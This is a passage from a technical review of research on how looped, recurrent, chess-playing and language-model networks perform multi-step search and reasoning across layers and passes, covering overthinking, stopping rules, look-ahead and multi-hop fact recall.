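Running the network for longer works only if the block does the same thing on pass 8 as on pass 4, and if any passes after the search has finished preserve the answer. Training that scores the output only after a fixed number of passes doesn't guarantee either condition.

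### From five extra passes to thousands

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums. The prefix-sum task is the parity task from the running-product experiments, with an output at every position of a string of bits. The maze networks take an image of a maze as input and mark the shortest route. They were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels and tested on mazes of 13 × 13 pixels. Walls also take up pixels, so these mazes are grids of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells.

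Schwarzschild's team compared the recurrent networks with feed-forward networks that had the same design but separate weights in every layer. At an effective depth of 44, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward networks solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes after 20 passes and more than 70% after 25. The team took each answer from the pass on which the network was most confident, which can hide a decline on later passes.

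Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that these networks, which they call *deep thinking networks*, often lost correct answers when they ran for too long. They named this problem *overthinking*. The looped transformers that computed running products had the same problem. Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent overthinking.

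The first, *recall*, gives the network the original input again on every pass. If h is the network's state and x is the input, the update changes from

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ)

to

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x)

Breadth-first search has the second form because every round reads the graph. Without recall, the state is the network's only record of the maze, so if a pass damages that record, the network cannot restore it.

The second change is a *progressive loss*. During training, the network first runs for a random number of passes, n. The training program treats the resulting state as a new starting point and scores the answer after a further random number of passes, k, where n + k is at most 30. It adjusts the weights only for their effect on the last k passes. The full training loss is

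L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive

where L_full is the ordinary loss after all 30 passes and α sets the balance. The network has to improve a half-finished answer without knowing how many passes produced it, which discourages it from learning something special to do on, say, pass 5.

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of network reached at any number of passes. All the networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes or 32-bit strings.

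| Network | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 512-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
| With progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% | 11.3% |
| With recall | 99.9% | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| With both | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. On long strings, the progressive loss mainly saves time, because accuracy peaks after 237 passes instead of 466. The averages leave out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including one in five of the maze networks with recall. On chess, recall and the progressive loss together raised peak accuracy only from 78.8% to 82.7%, but the network needed both to keep its accuracy over many passes.

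The largest maze that Bansal and colleagues show measures 801 × 801 pixels, or 401 × 401 cells. A network trained with at most 30 passes solved this single example in 10,000 passes according to the caption, or 20,000 according to the main text. The stated depth of 100,004 layers matches 20,000 passes, because each pass has five layers and the rest of the network has four. On 100 mazes of 201 × 201 pixels, their networks solved 74% with 2,000 passes and never got more than seven pixels wrong on any maze.

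### Replacing the state

Bansal and colleagues also changed the state of their maze networks partway through a run. They added random noise after the first pass, set the state to zero, or replaced it with the state the network had reached after 50 passes on a different maze. The table shows the average number of passes to a solution on 13 × 13 mazes, with peak accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's state |
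|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 27.7 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| With progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| With recall | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| With both | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

A network without recall can't recover when its state is replaced, because that state held its only copy of the maze. Networks with recall went back to solving their input maze. They also recovered when the team wiped the state after 50 passes, when they had already found the route.

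Swapping in the state from another maze is an interchange intervention, and the expected result depends on the algorithm. Breadth-first search never removes a node from its set of reached nodes. If it were given another maze's set, it would keep nodes it had not reached and could report a route where there was none. A network that recovers from the swap therefore isn't running ordinary breadth-first search on a set stored in that state. Value iteration with a discount below 1 would recover, since it converges to the same values from any starting point.

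Recovery is thus compatible with search steps, but it rules out a schedule in which pass k always holds the result of step k. If we swap the state after pass 50, pass 51 begins a new computation. The block's next update depends on how far the current state is from an answer, not on the number of passes so far. The network with both changes took longer to recover from the other maze's solution (28.8 passes) than from a blank state (22.5 passes).

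We may still be able to measure a rate by counting passes from the disturbance. Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after a prefix-sum network had finished, which reverses every correct output from that position onwards. The recovery time fell linearly as they moved the flipped bit towards the end of the string, as we would expect if the correction travels a constant number of positions per pass.

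### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned the state swap into a general measure in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A network is *path independent* on an input if it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with (x + 1)/2 is path independent because the result always approaches 1, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of additions.

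To score a network, Anil and colleagues run it on a batch of inputs until it reaches an end state for each one. They then run each input again, starting from the end state of a different input. The score is the cosine similarity between an input's two end states, averaged over the batch. It is 1 if the two end states point in the same direction for every input.

On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 0.32 solved 87% and one that scored 1.00 solved all of them. The team then searched for starting states that would most reduce accuracy, which fell to zero in the first network and stayed at 100% in the second. Across networks with many different training settings, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate when run for far more passes than in training.

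Some other property could have affected both the score and the accuracy, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of their prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both, and so did varying the number of passes. A penalty for reaching similar end states lowered both. This is reasonable evidence that path independence improves accuracy, although random starts and varied passes could also help in other ways.

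Path independence is useless without recall, because the network would forget its input and end in the same state for every maze. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a related result: the fixed points of a looped network without recall cannot depend strongly on the input. Recall and suitably placed normalization, which rescales the state, together reliably allow stable fixed points that do depend strongly on it.

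### Mazes that are harder in other ways

A network can reliably reach the same final state and still give a wrong answer. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from each of the last two projects, varying more than the size of the maze. The earlier claims held up well when only size changed. With 3,000 passes, the network from Bansal's team solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. The network from Anil's team, trained for path independence, became less accurate above 59 × 59.

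The earlier mazes, however, had no loops and always started in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes, the training size, fell from 100% to 72% for the first network and to 94% for the second. Loops lowered accuracy much more. The first network's output stopped changing after the thirtieth pass, so it had settled on wrong answers.

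The network's mistakes resembled those of an algorithm called *dead-end filling*. This algorithm closes every cell that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats until no such cells remain. If the example graph were a maze, the algorithm would close Y in the first round and X in the second, leaving the route from A to I. The number of rounds depends on the longest dead end, so a maze with an eight-hop route may need only two rounds. Every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm leaves loops in its answer, as did the network. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling, including the errors, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes.

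Even so, the network can't be running exactly this algorithm. Dead-end filling works even when the start has several neighbours. It also never reopens a closed cell, so it could not recover from another maze's state as Bansal's networks did. Agreement on outputs is only weak evidence of which cells the network has closed after a given pass. Knutson and colleagues mention some evidence from later work by Schwarzschild's team that the intermediate states also agree.

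When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on more varied mazes, with a few loops, overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks transferred less well to larger mazes. Their answers also no longer matched any algorithm the team could identify.

Bansal and colleagues described their networks as converging to fixed points. Knutson and colleagues examined passes 3,001 to 3,400 and found that on most mazes the state of Bansal's network kept alternating between two points, while its answer stayed correct. Anil's network reached a fixed point every time but still failed on some large mazes. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between how a network's state behaved in the long run and its accuracy.

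This is evidence against fixed points as an explanation of success, but not direct evidence against path independence, whose definition allows cycles. Knutson and colleagues did not test whether the cycle depended on the starting state. The failures on loops are a more serious limit, because training for path independence did not prevent them. The evidence that path independence predicts success comes mostly from larger or harder versions of the training problem.

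### Hops through stored facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on facts that the network had to store in its weights, whereas a maze network can read the maze from its input. The facts form a graph of 200 entities joined by 10 kinds of relation. Each prompt names an entity and a list of relations, and the network must name the entity at the end of the chain. As with running products, there are no branches to choose between.

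Looping should help because an untied transformer may store a fact in an early layer, where a later hop can't use it. In a two-hop experiment on a larger graph, Kohli and colleagues left 5% of the facts out of every training chain, so the networks saw those facts only one at a time. An eight-layer untied transformer never learned to combine them. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to, but only long after it had mastered the chains of other facts.

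For longer chains, training started with two hops and added another whenever accuracy reached 95%. Some networks ran for the same number of passes on every batch, while others ran for a random number between 2 and 8, most often near the middle of that range. In a second experiment, every network trained on chains of up to 12 hops, so that differences in training data could not explain the results.

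| Passes in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain with extra passes | Longest chain after training on up to 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| 2 to 8, varied | More than 16 | More than 24 | 19 |

A network that learns 16 hops in eight passes averages two hops per pass, so its passes do not correspond to single hops. Every network struggled with longer chains when it ran for only its usual number of passes, so extra passes were necessary. But they helped only networks that had trained with more than four passes. Varying the number of passes during training let the network learn longer training chains, but it did not help the network solve chains beyond that length when the training chains were the same.

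More passes eventually stopped helping. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct entity and its strongest rival. At every chain length, the gap grew to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, which left them more vulnerable to extra passes. The gap shrank more slowly in the network with varied passes, but that network gained nothing beyond about 15 passes on chains longer than those in its training. Feeding the input back on every pass, which had worked for mazes, did not solve the problem, so losing the input can't be the only cause of overthinking.

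The results also vary from run to run. Kohli and colleagues trained the five-pass network five times with ordinary starting weights. One run was stable but did not improve with extra passes, another was stable and improved, and the other three improved by varying amounts before losing accuracy. The main experiments used starting weights that made the block do nothing at first, which gave more consistent results.

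Networks did far better in an earlier version of the experiment, where those trained on up to 40 hops solved chains of 80, but this accuracy was not evidence that they computed all 80 hops. In that graph, one relation could lead from several entities to the same one, so the last few relations in a long chain almost determined the answer. Activation patching on a 60-hop chain confirmed that the network relied mainly on those last relations. Kohli and colleagues then redesigned the graph so that each relation leads from different entities to different entities, and the results in the table come from this version.

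### How a small bias grows

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, work out mathematically how overthinking arises in one simple network. The network decides which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. It starts from a matrix P that spreads a value from each node to its neighbours. After t passes, its state is

Hₜ = E + γᵐ (Pⁿ − E), where n = 3ᵗ and m = (3ᵗ − 1)/2

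The matrix E has the same value for every pair of nodes, and training determines γ. If γ were exactly 1, each pass would triple the number of spreading steps, and extra passes would do no harm.

Training usually makes γ slightly smaller. The values have not finished spreading after the last training pass, so the state still contains errors, and mixing in a little of E reduces the penalty for them. The harm is negligible at that depth, but it compounds with further passes. The power m is 13 after three passes, 364 after six and 3,280 after eight. If the term that describes the graph keeps 99% of its strength after three passes, it keeps about 75% after six and 8% after eight. As this term fades, the network begins to predict connections between separate parts of the graph.

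Too few passes leave distant nodes unconnected, so the network is right only within a limited range of passes. In one experiment, a network trained with three passes on chains of four nodes solved chains of 16 nodes after six passes, but failed with fewer or more. In theory, training with more passes widens this range by bringing γ closer to 1, but networks trained with six or eight passes sometimes barely improved during training. The analysis covers only a simplified form of attention. The block also receives the graph only at the start, so supplying it again at each pass (recall) might change the result.

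### Deciding when to stop

Breadth-first search stops when it finds the goal or when a round adds no new nodes. A recurrent network also needs a stopping test if it overthinks, meaning that it loses its answer when run for too many passes. Bansal and colleagues argue that a network that keeps its answer needs no such test, because the user can just run plenty of passes.

A recurrent network can learn when to stop. Graves proposed *adaptive computation time* in 2016, which Bansal and colleagues describe as an extra unit that estimates whether the computation should continue. A penalty during training discourages long runs. PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, treats the stopping time as a probability distribution and encourages the network to try different run lengths. It did better than Graves's method on prefix-sum problems harder than those in training. Both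 methods learn from training problems when stopping tends to work well, without checking whether a search has reached its goal, and the best time to stop may be different on larger problems.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, compared a learned stopping rule with three simpler ones. During training, the learned rule draws the number of passes at random from a distribution that it adjusts according to how good the resulting answers are. They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy if someone who knows the answer picks the best pass, and the second is the accuracy on the pass the rule picks.

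| Task | Always 20 passes | Passes equal to length | Length plus or minus up to 5 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
| Nested brackets | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
| Listing distinct symbols | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copying | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

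Networks trained with a fixed number of passes often reached the right answer on some pass, but not on the one the stopping rule picked. Randomly varying the number of passes during training nearly closed this gap, probably because the network had to be right on several neighbouring passes. The learned stopping rule gave the best results on three tasks. On copying, it produced very similar networks from run to run, but even on their best pass they did worse than the others. The stopping rule used in training therefore affects what the block learns to compute as well as when it stops.

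Another option is to stop when the output settles. Kohli and colleagues first stopped their networks when the predicted probabilities barely changed from one pass to the next, but this often happened too early. They got better results by also requiring the network to be confident. Predictions can stay the same while the search is still making progress. In the example graph, a network choosing between D and X at C may have no reason to change its prediction while its search moves from F to G. Checking whether the internal state has settled avoids this problem, but Knutson and colleagues note that a network that alternates between two states will never appear to settle.

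*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) applied the settling rule to Sokoban. Its network starts afresh before every move, unlike the Sokoban network that carries its plan from one move to the next. The new network runs a transformer block up to 16 times and stops once its action probabilities barely change. It did as well as a version that always ran 16 passes, although it stopped earlier in more than 95% of cases.

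In levels that the network solved, the average number of passes rose from 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining, so 18 extra pushes took only about four extra passes. Probes suggest that the passes mostly improve the next few moves. Accuracy in predicting the next push of an optimal solution rose from 50% to 75% between the first and sixteenth passes, but accuracy for the sixteenth push rose only from 27% to 30%.

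In levels the network failed to solve, the number of passes was not meaningfully related to the number of pushes remaining. The network's choice of action could stop changing even when it had not found a solution, whereas breadth-first search stops only when it has found the goal or explored every reachable state.

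## Computation that does not advance steadily with depth

Most of the orderly schedules so far come from small networks that learned a single task. Networks trained on chess games or ordinary text look much less orderly when researchers decode them layer by layer. Four patterns recur, and each could come from an irregular search or from a readout that misses part of a regular search. In the table, a network at node C of the example graph must choose between D, which leads to the goal I, and X, which leads to a dead end.

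| Pattern | What a researcher might decode | If the search is irregular | If only the readout is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, then burst | No node until layer 10, then E to I by layer 13 | The last layers do all the searching | Earlier layers extend the route at token positions the probe does not cover |
| Answer found, then dropped | D at layer 10, X at the output | The search changes its choice | The search still favours D, but something else decides the output |
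| Repeating stages | The same attention pattern on every pass | The search has stopped | The measurement misses the nodes that change between passes |
| Steps out of order | G before E | The network reaches G without going through E | E is present earlier in a form the probe cannot decode |

In the untied transformers whose nodes all became decodable in the last few layers, decodability stayed flat and then rose sharply. The Sokoban network drops squares from its plan, but this pruning is part of its search.

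### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search, which plays out many possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the network that proposes moves. This network takes a single board position and, in a single run, gives every legal move a probability. Even without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

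The network is a 15-layer transformer whose layers do not share weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. It scores a move using only the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

Jenner and colleagues tested the chess network Leela for look-ahead, using puzzles with one winning line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. The first move appears only to lose a knight unless the network takes the third into account. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

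For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the state of one square from the altered run into the normal run. In layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's landing square and the squares changed on the board, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55. In the last layers, the first move's landing square had the largest effect.

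One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Of the head's 4,096 connections between squares, this one was the strongest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

Other heads appear to work out what the third move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of one type of piece, so a knight head connects squares a knight's move apart. The team blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading that move's landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

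A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. But the probe takes the first move's landing square as input, so its accuracy does not show that the network selected the third move before the first.

Information seems to travel backwards, from the third move to the first. This fits look-ahead well, because a search that evaluates a move by its consequences has to pass results from later moves to earlier ones, as value iteration does. It would break the ordering rule for schedules if the network had to choose the first move before it could consider the third.

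Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Their choice of puzzles also favours positions that need look-ahead. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

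### A plateau in the middle layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded a choice of move from every layer of the same network. They adapted the logit lens by removing what later layers add to the state, keeping those layers' normalization, and applying the output head to all 64 squares. The players they obtained from the different layers then met in a tournament with 200 standard openings. The layers run from 0 to 14, and these are some of the Elo ratings:

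| State decoded | Input | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1030 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 89 points from layer 5 to layer 10, then by 1,151 points over the last three layers.

The middle layers keep changing the network's top-ranked move. Until the last few layers, the ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, although the intermediate players are about as decisive as the full network. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move is first a queen move, then a capture, a check by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. These changes look more like a series of rules of thumb than a search that reaches one move further at each layer.

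Look-ahead could still make progress during the plateau without affecting the decoded move. Around layer 10, the important information about the third move is on that move's landing square. The output head cannot use it to score the first move until attention has copied it to one of the first move's squares. The head in layer 12 appears to do this copying, and playing strength also starts to climb at layer 12, as this explanation predicts. This timing is only suggestive, because a whole layer changes at once and the largest gain comes two layers later.

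The plateau rules out a schedule in which every layer improves the chosen move by a similar amount. It is not evidence against look-ahead, because the logit lens can miss the results of look-ahead that have not yet reached the right square.

### Puzzles solved midway and lost at the output

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the full network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the full network to favour each of the player's later winning moves once the correct earlier moves had been played.

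The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The network evaluates positions better than it chooses moves. In 97.0% of cases, a second output, which predicts the game's result, gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen one.

The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead tests to see whether look-ahead had failed. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

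Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions, but one of their results suggests a more limited claim. They tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, other connections or simpler rules were enough to keep it there.

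Most of the loss happens at the very end. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the attention part of the last layer, so the perceptron that follows must displace it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

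Δc(layer) = Σₘ π(m) [ c(position after m) − c(current position) ]

Here c is the score for one feature and π(m) is the probability of move m under the layer's decoded policy. The policies decoded from late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then added a vector, calculated from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, to the state after layer 13. This made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength, the network gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved without the vector. Random vectors helped much less.

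This is good evidence that less caution produces better answers to puzzles. It is weaker evidence that caution had made the network drop answers it had already found, because with the same vector the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so bolder play should help whether or not the network had already found the solution.

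The network's caution might also come from its training target, which is how often a tree search visits each move, if that search avoids sacrifices too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the target would have favoured the solution. They suggest that caution is usually right in training games, and that the network also applies it to positions where caution is wrong.

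A network sometimes finds the correct answer to a puzzle in an intermediate layer but loses it by the final layer. These forgotten puzzles contradict the assumption that when a search finishes before the last layer, the remaining layers preserve its answer. They also show that a wrong output is poor evidence about what the earlier layers computed, and they do not refute look-ahead.

Language models may also lose correct answers for a reason as trivial as the prompt format. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on stories that required combining ten family relationships. Reading the middle layers with the logit lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but the model's output was right only 10% of the time. The top output was often a blank line to be filled in. Curth and colleagues think the prompt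 format may not have suited the model. If so, the layers could have found the relationship and the model failed only to present it.

### Stages that repeat on every pass

In looped language models, the same sequence of operations can recur on every pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four such models on 256 school mathematics questions. In three of them, Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a looped design, the state soon settled into a cycle. If h is the state at the start of a pass and F₁ to Fₖ are the layers of the block, this means that

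Fₖ( … F₂(F₁(h)) … ) = h

The first layer moves the state away from h, the next layers move it further, and the last one brings it back. The whole pass therefore has h as a fixed point, even though the state changes within the pass. This differs from the maze network that alternated between two states on successive passes. In the fourth model, Ouro, the state kept drifting without settling.

Blayney and colleagues then compared each pass with an ordinary language model, which tends to go through three broad stages. It mixes information between tokens, then forms representations useful for classifying the text, and finally refines its prediction of the next token. The team measured mixing by how evenly each position spreads its attention over earlier ones, and studied the other two stages using linear probes and the logit lens on multiple-choice questions.

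Within each pass, Ouro's mixing resembled that of a whole Llama model. Parcae's resembled a similar network's when trained with only one pass. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the repeated block handled the first and last stages, and the block repeated the middle ones. Huginn's pattern matched no ordinary model the researchers knew. They attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalization, which suppresses the very large activations that usually drive the stages.

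These repeated stages are compatible with one search step per pass, in which the block might match the current frontier with the edges, collect the next nodes and store them. But a block that repeatedly refined one answer could go through the same stages. The mixing measure cannot distinguish the two because it records how widely attention spreads, not where it goes. A head that reads the edge from D to E on one pass and the edge from E to F on the next could have the same score both times.

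The team also compared the attention patterns and found that each layer's pattern was very similar across passes. We would not expect this if most heads followed a moving frontier. But the comparison averaged over all the heads, so it could miss a few that did. As with the running products, similarity between passes after the state has settled is no evidence about earlier passes.

The readout can also vary within a pass. On Ouro's later passes, the logit lens's accuracy falls in the early layers and recovers by the end. Blayney and colleagues interpret this as the early layers converting the state out of the format used to predict tokens so that the block can process it again. A researcher might therefore see an answer disappear and return on each of these passes even though the network kept it throughout.

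Another experiment tested what keeps the stages regular. The team trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the state carries over directly to the next pass:

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + We + R(xₜ, e)

Here e is the input, which the network receives on every pass, W is a matrix of learned weights, and R is the non-linear part of the update. Training used eight passes on average and at most 16. With ρ at 0.25, the stages stayed nearly the same up to 128 passes and predictions did not get worse. With ρ at 1, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond the training range. Regular stages in these networks depend on a stable update, whether or not that update performs a search step.

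### Decoding Huginn pass by pass

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for one reasoning step per pass in Huginn. The model has two layers before its four-layer block and two after it, so 16 passes through the block give an effective depth of 68. The researchers used short calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model should compute 6 before 7.

Huginn answered only 19% of 2,000 such questions correctly. Lu and colleagues analysed 67 correct cases in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in the decoded ranking during the early passes, with the final result ahead. If each pass performed one operation, the intermediate result should have risen first. Their order reversed around the sixth pass in most examples. The team suggests that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but did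 not test this.

The decoded tokens depended heavily on the decoding method. Besides the logit lens, the team used a *coda lens*, which runs a state through the model's last two layers before applying the output head. For one state taken after the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words. Much of the apparent jumping within a pass therefore comes from the readout method. To compare the two results, the team used only the layer that worked best with each lens.

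Several explanations fit the missing sequence:

- Huginn may recall the answers to such easy sums without calculating an intermediate result.
- The four layers may do both operations in a single pass, which a reading taken once per pass cannot separate.
- The intermediate result may be at an earlier token position, or in a form that neither lens decodes. The team read only the last position.
- The passes may refine a single answer. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's states became more useful to a classifier over about ten passes and then stopped improving.

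Results on harder problems fit refinement better than step-by-step reasoning across passes. On school mathematics questions without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.11% with four passes to 4.93% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning, it reached 24.87% under the same strict scoring. If Huginn had learned to take another reasoning step on each pass, longer runs should have helped more.

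The decoding results are evidence against a slow schedule of one operation per pass, but they do not rule out a calculation that finishes in the first pass or two. Lu and colleagues agree that hidden steps may exist and recommend testing for them with activation patching. Such tests are harder on ordinary text because, as Sesodia and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the correct intermediate states are.

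### Second hops that start too late

Ordinary language models also have to combine facts to complete a sentence such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Like the experiments with stored facts, these prompts involve no branches to compare, so they test sequential steps but not search as a whole.

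Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six Llama and Pythia models on such questions. They removed questions that a model could still answer when either the song or the first relation was missing, since those answers could be guesses. They read the internal states with *Patchscopes*, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe the entity the state contains.

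They could decode the bridge entity at the end of the song's name in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. It usually appeared in the early layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 13.5. When they blocked attention between the two positions, the model often lost the answer, so information seems to pass from one to the other.

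Biran and colleagues propose that the model sometimes finishes the first hop too late. The second hop then has to use later layers, which may not store the necessary fact. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared later, at layer 11.9 on average, in questions that the model got wrong although it could answer each hop separately. In two of the six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

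*Back-patching* tests this idea by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the model again. This lets the model use its early layers a second time, much as looping would. For 32–66% of the questions that were originally answered incorrectly, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. These figures are upper limits, because the layers were chosen with the answer already known, and a 32-layer model offers 496 possible pairs.

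At the last token, moving a state from a late layer to an early one worked best, which fits the explanation. These findings support sequential hops and contradict only a schedule in which every layer can do the next hop equally well.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

On longer questions, the order can break down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, also used Patchscopes, on questions of two to four hops. For each entity, they recorded the first layer at which they could decode it. These are their unfiltered averages for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

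| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject's last token | Final answer, at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Biran and colleagues found that the bridge comes well before the answer with two hops, but with four, the answer comes first. The team also counted individual cases and found that this reversal became more common as the number of hops grew. These counts are useful because the averages alone could mislead, since the bridge and the answer may have been decoded in different sets of questions.

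An answer at layer 4 cannot depend on a bridge entity that the model computes only at layer 5, but it could be a guess. If a question asks for a continent, the model can list the likely candidates without following the chain. Liu and colleagues required the model to answer the full question and each hop correctly, but this does not remove questions that the model can guess.

They propose a similar explanation, in which early layers recall many facts that fit the context, including possible final answers, and attention in later layers selects from them. Consistent with this, the correct answer becomes much easier to decode at the last token in deeper layers.

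To see whether the early answers matter, the team replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, replacements in the early layers did more harm at the last few tokens than at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacements at the subject did much more harm.

GPT-J seems to rely partly on early associations, which is evidence against purely hop-by-hop reasoning on long questions. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, may form an early guess and still reach its final answer through the subject and the bridge. For that model, the reversal mainly shows that the first layer where an entity can be decoded does not reliably indicate when the model uses it.

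### Whether longer chains use more layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use more of their depth on longer problems, which they should do if they take one hop per layer. They measured depth use with a score that rises when later layers have more influence on the rest of the computation, and compared it across mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions with different numbers of hops. They also found that later operations in arithmetic used no more depth than earlier ones, and concluded that the models were not combining intermediate results.

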